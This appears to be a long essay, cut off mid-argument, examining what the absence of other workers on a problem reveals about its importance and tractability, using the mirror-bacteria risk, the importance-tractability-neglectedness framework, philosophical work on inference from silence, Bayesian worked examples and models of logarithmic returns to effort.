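# Neglectedness as evidence: what it shows about a problem that no one else is working on it

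## The question and the two opposite inferences from neglect

Neglectedness is a measure of how little effort, in people, money or attention, goes to a problem. Philanthropists, research funders and people choosing a career use it when they ask where one more worker or one more dollar would do the most good. Much of the writing on it comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to help others as much as possible. The general question is what a person can learn about a problem from the fact that nobody else is working on it. Some people see an empty field as a reason to enter, while others suspect that it is empty because the work isn't worth doing.

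The researcher James Smith encountered a case of this in mid-2024, when he heard about mirror bacteria, a possible threat that almost nobody was studying. These artificial organisms would have the same parts as ordinary bacteria, but in mirror-image form. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants. Nobody can make them yet, and TSL, a British plant-science laboratory, estimated that the capability was at least a decade away. If someone did make them, they could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

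Smith told the story to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, in an interview published in January 2026. He was sceptical at first, because strange scientific ideas about the end of the world are usually wrong. Within two weeks he had quit his other work, because the danger was large, it might be preventable, and few people were working on it. He estimated that even in late 2025 only about ten people were thinking about the risk full-time.

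Another researcher could have looked at the same headcount and decided not to work on mirror life. Scientists had speculated about it since the nineteenth century, so the researcher could have reasoned that if it threatened most multicellular species, some immunologist would surely have noticed by then.

### The three-factor framework

The usual tool for such choices breaks the value of extra work into three factors. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky first developed it around 2013 at GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, which 80,000 Hours then presented. The factors are:

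- Importance: how much good it would do to solve the problem, or a given share of it.
- Tractability: how much of the problem a given proportional increase in effort would solve.
- Neglectedness: how little effort goes to the problem now.

(80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* has "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability.) What the chooser wants to know is the marginal value of the work, which is the good done by one more unit of effort on top of what others do. A unit might be a year of someone's labour or a dollar. The three factors multiply to give it:

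$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra unit}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra unit}}$$

When we multiply the three fractions, "% solved" cancels between the first and second, and "% more resources" cancels between the second and third. This leaves good done per extra unit of resources.

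The last fraction looks more mysterious than it is. If a problem already has R units of resources, one more unit is an increase of one part in R. So the factor is simply 1/R, or 1 divided by total resources, as the forum writer sbehmer points out in *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* (2018). With ten people on mirror bacteria, an eleventh adds 10 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* (2026) has a figure of about 1,000 people for AI alignment and control, the work of making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them in check. One more person there adds 0.1 per cent. If the two problems were equal in importance and tractability, the extra person would do a hundred times as much good on mirror bacteria. (Nobody has shown that they are equal. Smith himself says only that mirror bacteria can be on a par with AI safety for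 some people, depending on their skills.)

The arithmetic assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before. If tractability stays the same as a field grows, going from 10 workers to 20 solves as large a share of the problem as going from 1,000 to 2,000, though the second step adds a hundred times as many people. 80,000 Hours argues that returns diminish because people take the best opportunities first. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already work hard on it, so a new donor will probably find less to do there. Critics such as the forum writer Arepo, in *Against neglectedness* (2017), think the framework puts too much weight on neglectedness.

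The formula breaks down at R = 0 because it would require dividing by zero, yet problems that nobody works on are exactly the ones that interest a would-be pioneer. In practice, 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million a year goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise, reasoning that even obscure problems usually attract some group.

### Three claims that people run together

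A person who calls a problem neglected may have any of three claims in mind:

- Neglect raises the value of extra work on the problem.
- Neglect is evidence that the problem is unimportant.
- Neglect is evidence that the problem is important.

Nothing in the framework supports the claim that neglect is evidence of importance. The importance factor is the good done per share of the problem solved, which does not depend on R. Preventing a mirror bacteria catastrophe would be worth just as much if twice as many people worked on the problem, or if no one did. A problem with only one part-time worker can have a high marginal value and still be minor.

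Part of the confusion comes from the word "neglected", which, as sbehmer notes, some people use for a problem that gets less effort than it should. Such a problem deserves more work by definition, but someone first has to establish how much effort it should get, and they can't do that by counting the people working on it. There is probably also a selection effect. Most of the neglected problems people hear about come from lists whose compilers were looking for large problems and left out the trivial ones that nobody works on either.

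A more careful version is that some problems are neglected for bad reasons. People in the future cannot vote or buy things, so 80,000 Hours expects governments and markets to give them too little weight, and thinks that anyone who does care about them can achieve an unusual amount. This is a respectable argument, but it depends on the explanation for the neglect and on a judgement that future people matter. More generally, Victor Matta argues in *Neglectedness is not enough* (2023) that the heuristic applies only when the neglect has a cause independent of the problem's relevance and tractability. When that condition holds, neglect is not evidence for or against a problem's importance.

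The claim that neglect raises the value of extra work is much better supported. Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* (2026), says that an extra person can have the greatest impact on problems that are big, solvable and neglected. Smith gives an example from a field of ten people. He says that in many countries a newcomer could probably become the national expert on mirror-life policy within weeks or months. But the claim compares problems that are equally important and tractable, and it doesn't help us find out whether they are.

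The best early statement of the sceptics' case is GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013), which Karnofsky wrote at about the time he was developing the framework. In an efficient financial market, traders spot profitable opportunities quickly, and an outsider rarely finds one they missed. Karnofsky thought that something similar, though much weaker, holds for doing good. People get recognition, pride and satisfaction from useful work, and many deliberately look for neglected areas. So people tend to take the easiest opportunities first, and a project that looks too good to be true deserves suspicion. He had expected to find far more outstanding unfunded projects than he did. But he also thought that a great deal of giving goes to inferior causes with little thought, so many good opportunities could remain even if few were easy to find.

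A reply in the 2026 forum thread *Resources for finding neglected scientific problems* calls neglectedness "often a trap" because when nobody is working on a problem, usually it is not a real problem, someone has already solved it, or there is some other obstacle, such as a lack of funders. *Why is effective altruism new and obvious?* (2014) argues that if effective altruism is so simple and so right, its supporters ought to worry about why it took so long to catch on.

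In an extreme case that sbehmer works through, all other donors are well informed, share one's values and try to maximise their impact. They move money from causes where the next dollar does less good to causes where it does more, until every funded cause has the same marginal value. A cause then goes unfunded only if even its first dollar would do less good than that. Neglect in this case is evidence of low marginal value, but the reason might be that the problem is hard to solve, not that it is unimportant. Ageing is a real example. According to 80,000 Hours, it accounts for almost two thirds of global ill health, yet few institutes work directly on its causes, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard.

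So neglect can raise the value of extra work and count against the problem at the same time. Write I for importance and T for tractability. The expected marginal value of work on a problem with R units of resources is

$$\frac{E[\,I \times T \mid R\,]}{R}$$

where the top line is one's best estimate of importance times tractability, given how much effort others put in. A small R makes the whole fraction larger. It may also lower the estimate on top. Suppose two problems look equally good until someone discovers that one has a tenth as many workers as the other. If that discovery makes the quieter problem look half as good, it still comes out five times ahead. If it makes it look twenty times worse, it falls behind. In sbehmer's world of perfect donors the two effects cancel exactly among funded causes. Real donors are less informed than that and want different things, so the size of the correction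 is an empirical matter, and it will differ from one problem to another.

### The puzzle as an argument

The sceptical thought, in its strongest form, is a deductive argument that a pioneer should always stop. The reconstruction below is not taken from any particular writer.

1. If a problem is important and someone can know that it is, then other people can know it too.
2. If other people can know it, some of them do know it.
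3. If some people know it, at least one of them works on the problem.
4. No one works on the problem.
5. Therefore the problem is unimportant, or no one can know that it is important.

The argument is valid. The first three premises imply that somebody would be working on the problem if it were knowably important, and the fourth implies that nobody is. A researcher who accepts the conclusion has no reason to continue working on the problem, whichever half of the conclusion is true. She can reject the conclusion only by denying a premise.

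If the scientists who now warn about mirror bacteria are right, the case shows that at least one premise can fail. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation was funding an attempt to make mirror cells, and nobody was studying the danger in any depth. The premise that failed was that if people can know something, some of them do. Most of the relevant evidence was already in the scientific literature, and several authors had mentioned the risk in passing over the previous twenty or thirty years, but no one had put it together. Smith reports that everyone at the workshop where the project began thought it sounded like a cool idea, and that no immunologists or ecologists were there. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some of the scientists recall that they had been looking forward to success. They changed their minds once they saw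 the analysis, and several went on to work on the problem, co-writing the 38-author paper that raised the alarm in *Science* in December 2024.

Neglect often doesn't mean that people think a problem is unimportant. They may stay away because it looks intractable, because no one will pay for the work, or because each expects somebody else to do it. They may also care about different things. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Brian Tomasik gave the example of someone who gives insect suffering nearly as much weight as the suffering of large animals. Such a person should expect to find large opportunities that everyone else has passed over. Karnofsky agreed up to a point, but replied that a person who keeps seeing wonderful, ignored opportunities because of unusual values has "not an overwhelming reason, but a reason" to doubt those values. That seems about right, provided that other people's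 values track the same thing as one's own.

The premise that others can know what one person can know is harder to reject. A person with unpublished data or a rare combination of training can honestly deny it for a while, but anyone whose case rests on published papers cannot, and has to explain why nobody else drew the same conclusion.

Anyone who believes that no one else is working on a problem should check before inferring anything from it, because the belief is often false. GiveWell once picked research on research methods as its best guess at a promising but ignored area, then found that several major funders were already interested in it. It also looked into asteroid impacts, a seemingly far-fetched danger, and found that tens of millions of dollars were going to detection. Relevant work can also be classified as something else. For example, most progress against ageing probably comes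 from general biomedical research.

The argument would also undermine itself if people believed it. Everyone who learned of an important new problem would see no one working on it and give up. The premise that people who know of an important problem will work on it would then be false, and the neglect would no longer reflect anyone's judgement of the problem.

Only a weaker, probabilistic version of the inference survives. The absence of other workers is some evidence against a problem, and how strong that evidence is depends on how likely others were to have noticed the problem and acted. Smith's practice fits this version fairly well. He thinks the vast majority of ideas like this one turn out to be nothing, but that the "one in 100" that does not (a figure of speech, not a measured rate) makes them worth checking properly. He did not commit himself because of the neglect alone, since by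 then leading immunologists, ecologists and synthetic biologists had looked for a hole in the analysis and failed to find one.

Someone can also accept that a problem is important, and that everyone can know this, but still leave it alone for now because they expect others to work on it once it becomes urgent. This is the deferral argument. On this view, an early worker only does sooner what others would have done anyway, and could do more good on a problem that no one will ever take up. R counts the effort going to a problem today, so the formula has no separate term for future effort. 80,000 Hours admits it has no general way to allow for such effort, and suggests asking how likely it is that someone else will step in.

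## When silence is evidence: the claim that someone would be working on it by now

People often conclude that something is false because a source that would have reported it has not. A New Yorker who hears that the Yankees have moved their stadium to Connecticut can use this inference from silence to dismiss the story without checking it, because if it were true, she would have heard about it by now. The sceptic's case against a neglected problem has the same form, with "someone would be working on it by now" in place of "I would have heard about it by now". In *Relying on Others* (2010), the philosopher Sanford Goldberg worked out when beliefs based on silence are reliable, and his conditions are a good place to start testing the sceptic's case.

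*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* gives the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She doesn't believe it, because she would have heard about it through the New York Times or the Washington Post if it were true. On Goldberg's account, her true belief that Canada has not declared war counts as knowledge if five conditions hold and she isn't right merely by luck. The right-hand column restates each condition in terms of research effort.

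| Condition | When Victoria rejects the story | When someone infers from neglect |
|---|---|---|
| A source exists | Some newspaper makes it its business to report wars. | Some group of researchers has the training and the remit to study problems of this kind. |
| It covers the domain reliably | The newspaper regularly finds out about such events and publishes them. | The group regularly spots the important problems in its area and starts work on them. |
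| Enough time has passed | News of a war would be on the website within an hour or so. | Since the key evidence appeared, the group has had time to notice it, find money and begin. |
| The source is silent | Victoria has come across no report of a war. | No one is working on the problem. |
| The hearer would have received a report | Her internet connection works. | The person would have come across the work if it existed. |

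For some problems, it is easy to show that someone would be working on them by now. Suppose a newcomer worries that a filling material, which dentists have put into millions of teeth over several decades, makes patients go blind within a week. Patients would have complained to their dentists and eye doctors, and decades are ample time to notice an effect that takes a week. If a search of the medical journals finds nobody studying the question, the newcomer should drop it. But suppose the worry is a slight rise in dementia forty years after the filling. Few doctors would connect the two, and many patients might not have had the filling for long enough. Finding no research would then be much weaker evidence against the worry.

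The racial injustice paper gives an example of this reasoning failing. Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s, hears a co-worker say that the police keep pulling over Black drivers in his neighbourhood for no legitimate reason. Jim rejects this because he thinks the Detroit Free Press would have reported it. He is wrong, and the paper identifies two causes. Prejudice makes newspapers less likely to uncover and print such stories, so their coverage is unreliable. The unjust structure of the society also makes the stories that do appear less likely to reach people like Jim.

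The silence about mirror bacteria met few of the conditions for counting as evidence against the risk. Immunologists and ecologists existed, but it was apparently nobody's job to ask what an organism that didn't yet exist would do to an immune system. The people who did think about mirror cells were mostly hoping to build them. The silence was also incomplete, because several authors had mentioned the risk, though only in passing remarks that were easy to miss. The long history of speculation about mirror life gives the sceptic little support either, because those years count as evidence only if someone spent them looking for the risk.

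Goldberg distinguishes knowledge from justified belief. Knowledge requires that the five conditions actually hold, while justification requires that the believer have a proper sense of whether her community's ways of gathering and spreading news make them likely to hold. If the Times happened to be unable to report foreign news for an hour, Victoria would be wrong to think that she would have heard, but she would still be justified because the thought is nearly always true. Similarly, a biologist can reasonably drop an odd worry because her field normally catches such things, even though the worry may turn out to be right. But the field's good record makes this reasonable only for the kinds of danger the field is set up to catch.

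### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, merge Goldberg's first three conditions into one, which they call epistemic coverage. They argue that where coverage is good, for a high proportion of claims *p*, a person who relies on the source has evidence for *p* if and only if *p* is true. Suppose this equivalence holds for both *p* and not-*p*, and she has no evidence for *p*. Then *p* is false, so not-*p* is true, and she therefore has evidence for not-*p*. So in a well-covered domain, anyone who lacks good evidence for a claim has good evidence against it.

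Pedersen and Kallestrup say "a high proportion" because even good sources make mistakes. In December 2012, for example, Der Spiegel published an obituary of the elder George Bush, who was still alive. Neglected problems raise a different difficulty, because the equivalence leaves no room for cases where nobody has evidence either way, which is usual when nobody has studied a problem. Pedersen and Kallestrup also accept the philosopher Axel Gelfert's requirement that evidence must spread beyond whoever first picked it up, which the scattered remarks about mirror bacteria never did.

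Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses probability to reach a similar limit. Tracks in the snow around a cabin are more likely if a bear has visited than if none has, so finding no tracks makes a visit less likely. This inference fails if a friend staying at the cabin covers up any tracks that appear. It also fails if nobody looks, because a person who stays indoors will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. For the same reason, Stephens says, if no one has looked for a drug's harmful side effects, the lack of evidence for them isn't even slight evidence that the drug is safe.

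The drug example is awkward for the sceptic. If nobody is working on a problem, then more or less nobody is looking for evidence of it, so the lack of published evidence for the danger counts for little. The sceptic has to argue less directly that competent people glanced at the question, or would have done, and judged that it didn't deserve a proper look. Neglect is evidence against the problem if people considered it and moved on, but hardly any evidence if no one ever looked, and an outsider will often struggle to tell which happened.

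How much an absence counts also depends on how surprising it is. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* summarises the philosopher Elliott Sober's view that an absence is strong evidence only where finding something was very likely. Otherwise, the difference it makes is so small that, in Sober's words, "it often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference". The Victorian geologist Dugald Bell, one of the first people credited with the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", himself treated an absence as evidence in 1897. He argued that the sea had not covered the land where certain stray boulders lay, because it would have left traces in innumerable places and hardly any had turned up. Neglect counts against a problem in the same way if many separate groups had the means to notice the problem and a reason to take it up.

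Brewer thinks Sober's view leaves out a good use of absence. Many geologists believe that blueschist, a type of rock, forms only where one tectonic plate slides under another, and nobody has found any older than about a billion years. Some infer that the plates weren't moving before then. Others reply that the older rock eroded away, or that the plates moved without making any. Brewer argues that geologists should treat the absence as evidence even if old rock was unlikely to survive, because this gives them a framework for testing the explanations. This is doubtful as an account of evidence, since a good reason to investigate a hypothesis isn't a reason to believe it. But it is excellent advice for a researcher who finds a problem that no one is working on, because she should ask why that is and then check the answer.

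For silence to be good evidence, the people who might have noticed a problem also need to be independent of one another. Suppose twenty specialists each have a 10 per cent chance of spotting an important danger. If their chances are independent, the probability that all twenty miss it is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. If they read the same journals and trust the same few colleagues, so that either all of them notice or none do, that probability is 90 per cent.

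An epistemic bubble is a network that leaves out relevant information, often without anyone intending it. People inside one can sincerely believe that they would have heard by now, and so dismiss an outsider who is trying to tell them. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, points out that Goldberg's kind of inference involves very little back-and-forth argument. This makes it quick, but people in a bubble might have been able to find their mistake only by arguing with the outsider. People who worry about an obscure danger can be in a bubble too. They may believe that no one else works on it because they never read the people who do.

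### Knowing about a danger and acting on it

Unlike Victoria's reasoning, the argument from neglect must also assume that someone who knew of the problem would work on it. Newspapers print news because that is their business, but a scientist who learns of a danger may mention it to a colleague and go back to her own research.

Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, discusses an inference similar to the sceptic's. Lay people often dismiss an objection to mainstream science because they think experts would have dealt with it by now if it were a good one. Levy thinks they can be justified in this if they are justified in believing that experts would have addressed any objection worth addressing, that a good enough objection would have changed expert opinion, and that news of the change would have reached the public. The sceptic's inference from neglect also requires that somebody who accepted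 that the danger was real would have gone to work on it, and something as ordinary as a lack of funding can prevent that.

Levy also restricts the inference to the broad outlines of matters that the public cares about. Suppose a video puts the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.45 to 3.98 degrees, when the official range is 2.5 to 4. A viewer who hasn't heard this elsewhere can't dismiss it for that reason, because the media wouldn't report so small a change. They wouldn't rush to report a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini either. A danger that nobody has yet publicised is at least as obscure, so the public's ignorance of it is very weak evidence that it isn't real.

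We should treat the absence of warnings about a danger separately from the absence of work on it. A sceptic who has read a warning can no longer argue that she would have heard about the danger if it were real. She can still point out that people who know about it are doing nothing, but their inaction may reflect their circumstances more than their opinion of the danger.

### A worked example

Write *I* for the claim that a problem is important, *U* for the claim that it is unimportant, and *N* for the observation that no one is working on it. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of importance after the observation:

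$$P(I \mid N) = \frac{P(N \mid I)\,P(I)}{P(N \mid I)\,P(I) + P(N \mid U)\,P(U)}$$

Imagine 1,000 problems that someone has proposed, of which 100 are important. This makes the prior probability 10 per cent. Suppose that 95 per cent of the 900 unimportant problems attract no effort, which is 855 of them. The result then depends on how often important problems go without workers. (The figures are only illustrations.)

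| Chance that no one works on an important problem | Important problems with no workers | Unimportant problems with no workers | Probability that a problem with no workers is important |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 855 | 0.2% |
| 30% | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |
| 90% | 90 | 855 | 9.5% |

In the top row the sceptic is nearly right, because neglect leaves about one chance in 430 that *I* is true. In the bottom row neglect hardly changes the probability. The rows differ in their likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is P(*N* | *I*) divided by P(*N* | *U*), and it rises from about 1/48 in the top row to about 1/3 in the middle and nearly 1 at the bottom. The blinding filling belongs near the top. Nobody knows where mirror bacteria belonged before 2024, but they were probably closer to the bottom, since the relevant specialists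 had barely met.

The same arithmetic shows how much the step from knowing to acting matters. Suppose an important danger has a 90 per cent chance of prompting a public warning, and a warning has a 50 per cent chance of leading anyone to work on the danger. Then an important danger has a 10 per cent chance of going unmentioned, but a 55 per cent chance of having no workers. Suppose also that for an unimportant problem both chances are still 95 per cent. Someone who learns that nobody has given a warning should lower their probability that the danger is important from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent, while someone who learns only that nobody is working on it should lower theirs to about 6 per cent.

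People who count work on a problem as evidence that it is important can't consistently ignore neglect. In the middle row of the table, 115 of the 1,000 problems attract some effort (70 important ones and 45 unimportant ones), so finding even one team at work would raise the probability of importance from 10 per cent to 61 per cent. The prior probability must equal the average of the probabilities after finding a team and after finding none, weighted by how likely each result is, so finding no team must lower the probability at least slightly.

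We still have to weigh the lower probability against the greater value of an extra worker in an empty field. If she is ten times as useful there, that outweighs the drop in probability in the middle row but not in the top row.

### Could neglect ever count in favour of a problem?

Dividing both sides of Bayes' theorem by the prior gives

$$\frac{P(I \mid N)}{P(I)} = \frac{P(N \mid I)}{P(N)}$$

Neglect raises the probability of importance only if the right-hand side is greater than 1. P(*N*), the overall chance that a problem has no workers, is a weighted average of P(*N* | *I*), the chance for important problems, and P(*N* | *U*), the chance for unimportant ones. P(*N* | *I*) can be above this average only if it is also above P(*N* | *U*). So neglect is evidence of importance only if people are more likely to ignore important problems than unimportant ones. Even then the effect may be tiny.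 With the figures above, the probability would rise only from 10 to 10.5 per cent if nobody worked on any important problem.

Concealment usually cancels the inference rather than reversing it. Stephens's friend covers up every track, so clean snow is no evidence of whether a bear came. For clean snow to suggest a bear, the friend would also have to stamp fake tracks into it on the nights when no bear came. Similarly, Jim's newspaper in Detroit was unlikely to report real police injustice, but it was probably no more likely to report injustice that hadn't happened. Its silence was therefore no evidence either way about whether the police were guilty. Indifference has much the same effect. If nobody cares about future people, nobody will study threats to them, whether serious or trivial.

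Neglect is evidence that a problem is important only if something draws people towards minor problems and away from major ones. This might happen in a field where small questions make for quick papers, while large ones look hopeless or slightly ridiculous. Suppose that 10 per cent of the problems in such a field are important, and that no one is working on 60 per cent of the important problems and 40 per cent of the unimportant ones. Then learning that a problem is neglected raises the probability that it is important from 10 per cent to 14 per cent. Secrecy could have the same effect if governments concealed only the most dangerous work. But neglect can't be evidence of importance for problems in general, because there are endless trivial questions that no one will ever study.

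### Problems with rewards attached

Some people argue that if solving a neglected problem would bring rewards, the problem must be intractable, because a lack of motive can't explain the neglect. For example, an economist or political scientist who made real progress on forecasting or international conflict could expect to benefit from it, and governments would have selfish reasons to use the results.

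The argument leaves out ignorance, since a reward attracts only people who know they could win it. Mirror bacteria are a fairly clear counterexample. Many scientists would love to publish a major paper in *Science*, yet for years no one wrote the one on mirror bacteria, and when a group finally tried, they succeeded. The example shows only that establishing the danger was feasible, not that preventing it is. Rewards may also come too late to help, since a prize for the finished solution doesn't pay salaries in the first five years.

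People may not avoid hard problems when the rewards are large. Physicists have worked on fusion power for generations, although it is extremely difficult. If glamorous, difficult problems tend to attract many researchers, a lack of researchers is weaker evidence of difficulty than people who make this argument assume.

The fact that no one is working on a problem can be reasonable evidence that it is intractable, but it falls well short of proof. Suppose everyone agrees that a problem is important and well rewarded, and it is equally likely to be tractable or intractable. Suppose also that the chance that no one works on it is 20 per cent if it is tractable and 80 per cent if it is not. Finding that no one is working on it then raises the probability that it is intractable from 50 to 80 per cent. But if half of the neglected intractable problems would have attracted people because of their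 glamour, the 80 per cent chance of no workers falls to 40, and the probability of intractability rises only to 67 per cent.

### Someone has to be first

The most popular reply to the sceptic is that every important problem had no one working on it until somebody started. If neglect always meant that a problem was unimportant, no one could ever have been the first to work on an important one.

The coelacanth, which Brewer mentions, is a similar case. Palaeontologists believed this fish had died out in the Cretaceous, because they had found no later fossils of it. In 1938 someone caught a live one off South Africa. Anyone who had insisted a year earlier that coelacanths still existed would have been right, even though the experts disagreed.

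The reply that someone has to be first defeats a strict rule that pioneers should always stop, but it gives any particular pioneer very little reason to continue. The middle row of the table contains 30 important problems and 855 unimportant ones that no one is working on. A newcomer to any of these 885 problems could give the same reply, so it doesn't help show which problems are important.

The reply is much better when something has just changed. In the first weeks after a surprising result, nobody will have had time to start work on the problem it raises, whether or not that problem matters. The chance of seeing no workers is then close to 100 per cent either way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and neglect is almost no evidence against the problem. A would-be discoverer ought therefore to be able to say what is new, such as a measurement or a technique. If all the necessary ideas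 and results have been in print for thirty years, she needs another explanation for why nobody used them, such as their being in the journals of fields whose members don't talk to each other.

### What a lone worker can know

According to the deductive argument against pioneers, a neglected problem may be important, but if it is, no one can know that. This objection would be serious if knowledge required other people's agreement. We do usually depend on others. Levy argues that even experts working in their own fields rely on trust, because they use tools they don't fully understand and data they gathered with other people. A lone worker can't rely on anyone's verdict on the problem as a whole, since nobody has reached one.

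She can still get the individual facts from specialists. An immunologist can tell her how the body recognises bacteria, an ecologist what limits their spread, and a synthetic biologist how far anyone is from building a mirror cell. None of them has to believe that mirror bacteria are a threat. She only has to supply the reasoning that connects these facts, and she should be able to write it down in enough detail for each specialist to check.

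Her own confidence is a poor substitute for this. Levy observes that relying on good experts to dismiss a bad objection may feel the same as relying on bad experts to dismiss a good one. The same is surely true of rejecting the experts' view, since a crank can feel as certain as a real discoverer.

She can show her reasoning to people who have the skill to find a fatal flaw and would enjoy finding it. This meets Stephens's requirement that somebody look. Suppose she starts at 3.4 per cent, the middle row of the table. Reviewers find a fatal flaw in 90 per cent of the cases where the problem is unimportant, and wrongly think they have found one in 20 per cent of the cases where it is important. If the first group finds nothing, the probability rises to about 22 per cent. If a second group, working independently, also finds nothing, it rises to about 69 per cent, which is higher than it was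 before she counted everyone else's lack of interest as evidence.

She doesn't need to know the problem is important before she begins. A 3.4 per cent chance of a catastrophe can justify a few weeks of checking, though probably not a change of career. Smith seems to have been right to wait until specialists had checked the analysis before giving up his other work.

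## Models of scarce effort and the value of one more worker

A researcher who thinks that a neglected problem may be important still has to work out how much more she would achieve there than in a busier field. The usual estimate comes from a simple curve. Let *r* be the total effort on a problem, say in worker-years, and suppose that the good done grows with the logarithm of *r*:

$$B(r) = V \ln r$$

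V is a constant that combines the problem's importance and its tractability. Each doubling of effort adds the same amount, about 0.69V. The marginal value is the slope of the curve:

$$\frac{dB}{dr} = \frac{V}{r}$$

If two problems have the same V and one has had a tenth of the effort, an extra worker-year on that one does ten times as much good. This result holds only if progress at least roughly follows this curve. *Concave and convex altruism* derives the three-factor formula in this way, and warns that the neat algebra can make the result look true by definition.

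### Why returns might be logarithmic

In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to expect this curve. He imagines a problem that stays completely unsolved until total effort reaches some threshold, D, and is then completely solved. For some problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, nobody knows D even to the nearest power of ten. His rough test for this kind of uncertainty is whether, for every figure X, one would put the chance that D lies between X and 10X at 30 per cent or less.

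He then treats every order of magnitude in the plausible range as equally likely. If the range runs from *x* to *y*, the chance of solving the problem by the time total effort reaches *z* is

$$\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

and one more unit of effort at *z* adds 1/(*z* ln(*y*/*x*)) to that chance.

Suppose a problem's difficulty, D, could be anything from 10 to 1,000,000 worker-years, with a 20 per cent chance of falling in each of the five orders of magnitude. Going from 100 worker-years to 1,000 then has a 20 per cent chance of solving the problem. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 has the same chance but takes ten times as much work. One more worker-year adds about 0.087 percentage points at 100 and 0.0087 at 1,000. This tenfold advantage follows from ignorance about the difficulty, even though the problem has no easy parts for the first workers to take.

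These chances apply before anyone starts work. If people have already spent *z* without success, D must be larger than *z*, and the chance from one more unit becomes 1/(*z* ln(*y*/*z*)). This is 0.109 per cent at 100 worker-years and 0.0145 per cent at 1,000, so the problem with less work behind it is only 7.5 times as good. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very hard cases and no upper limit. Under that distribution, the chance is a constant divided by *z*, so a problem with a tenth of the work behind it is exactly ten times as good. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014), a follow-up, derives a formula much like the three-factor one from the same model.

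The argument weakens as people learn more about the difficulty. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because $2 million couldn't supply billions of people. Cotton-Barratt's own example is a task that includes 1,000 units of predictable work, so the first 999 units can't finish it, however lucky the workers are. The problem may also be impossible to solve, so the estimate has to be multiplied by the probability that it can be solved.

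Neglectedness is usually measured by how many people work on a problem now, but the curve describes all the effort ever spent on it. A field that employed thousands of people in the 1970s and employs ten today is further along its curve than a new field with ten.

*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) extends the claim from single problems to whole fields. Suppose a field has ten problems that take about 1 worker-year each, ten that take about 10 and ten that take about 100, and that the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. If people start with the easiest, the first ten take about 10 worker-years in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each batch does the same amount of good as the one before but takes ten times as much work.

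Returns can be roughly logarithmic even if people don't choose problems well. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, whose workers split their effort evenly among all the unsolved ones. If returns were logarithmic, a unit of effort after 1,000 units would be a fifth as productive as one after 200. In his spreadsheet, it was about a quarter as productive. The fit was worse near the end of the field, where doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut productivity by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.

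Evidence from science and drug development suggests that returns to effort are logarithmic. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources for science grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has been roughly constant although spending has grown exponentially, but he accepts that running out of easy drugs may not fully explain this.

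How fast returns seem to diminish also depends on whether progress is measured in percentage or absolute terms. In the comments on sbehmer's *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a defender of the heuristic cited research showing that innovation needs more and more researchers. sbehmer replied that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but that each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors a year. Anyone who cares about the number of lives saved, rather than the percentage increase, would want the absolute measure.

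Returns may diminish more slowly in new fields. Cotton-Barratt mentions work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the number of all contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. (The number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress.) We can allow for different rates by writing the marginal value as V/*r*^η, where a larger η means that returns diminish faster. Logarithmic returns have η = 1 and square-root returns have η = 0.5. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that in 2021 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used η = 0.375 to model GiveWell's returns. If two problems have the same V and one gets a tenth of the effort, its marginal value is 10 times as high with η = 1, but only 3.2 times as high with η = 0.5 and 2.4 times with η = 0.375. Neglected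 fields are often young, so the factor of ten may be least reliable for them.

### When other people know something

Everything so far has assumed that the quiet problem and the busy one have the same V. sbehmer's model drops this assumption by splitting V into two parts:

$$\text{impact}_i = (P_i + u_i)\,\ln r_i$$

Here P is the importance and tractability of problem *i* as they appear to the person choosing, and *u* is the part she can't see. Among problems that look equally good to her, *u* averages zero. Her best estimate of the marginal value is

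$$\frac{P_i + E[u_i \mid r_i, P_i]}{r_i}$$

so what matters is whether the effort other people put in tells her anything about *u*. Take two problems that both look to her like a 10. The quiet one has 10 workers and the busy one has 100.

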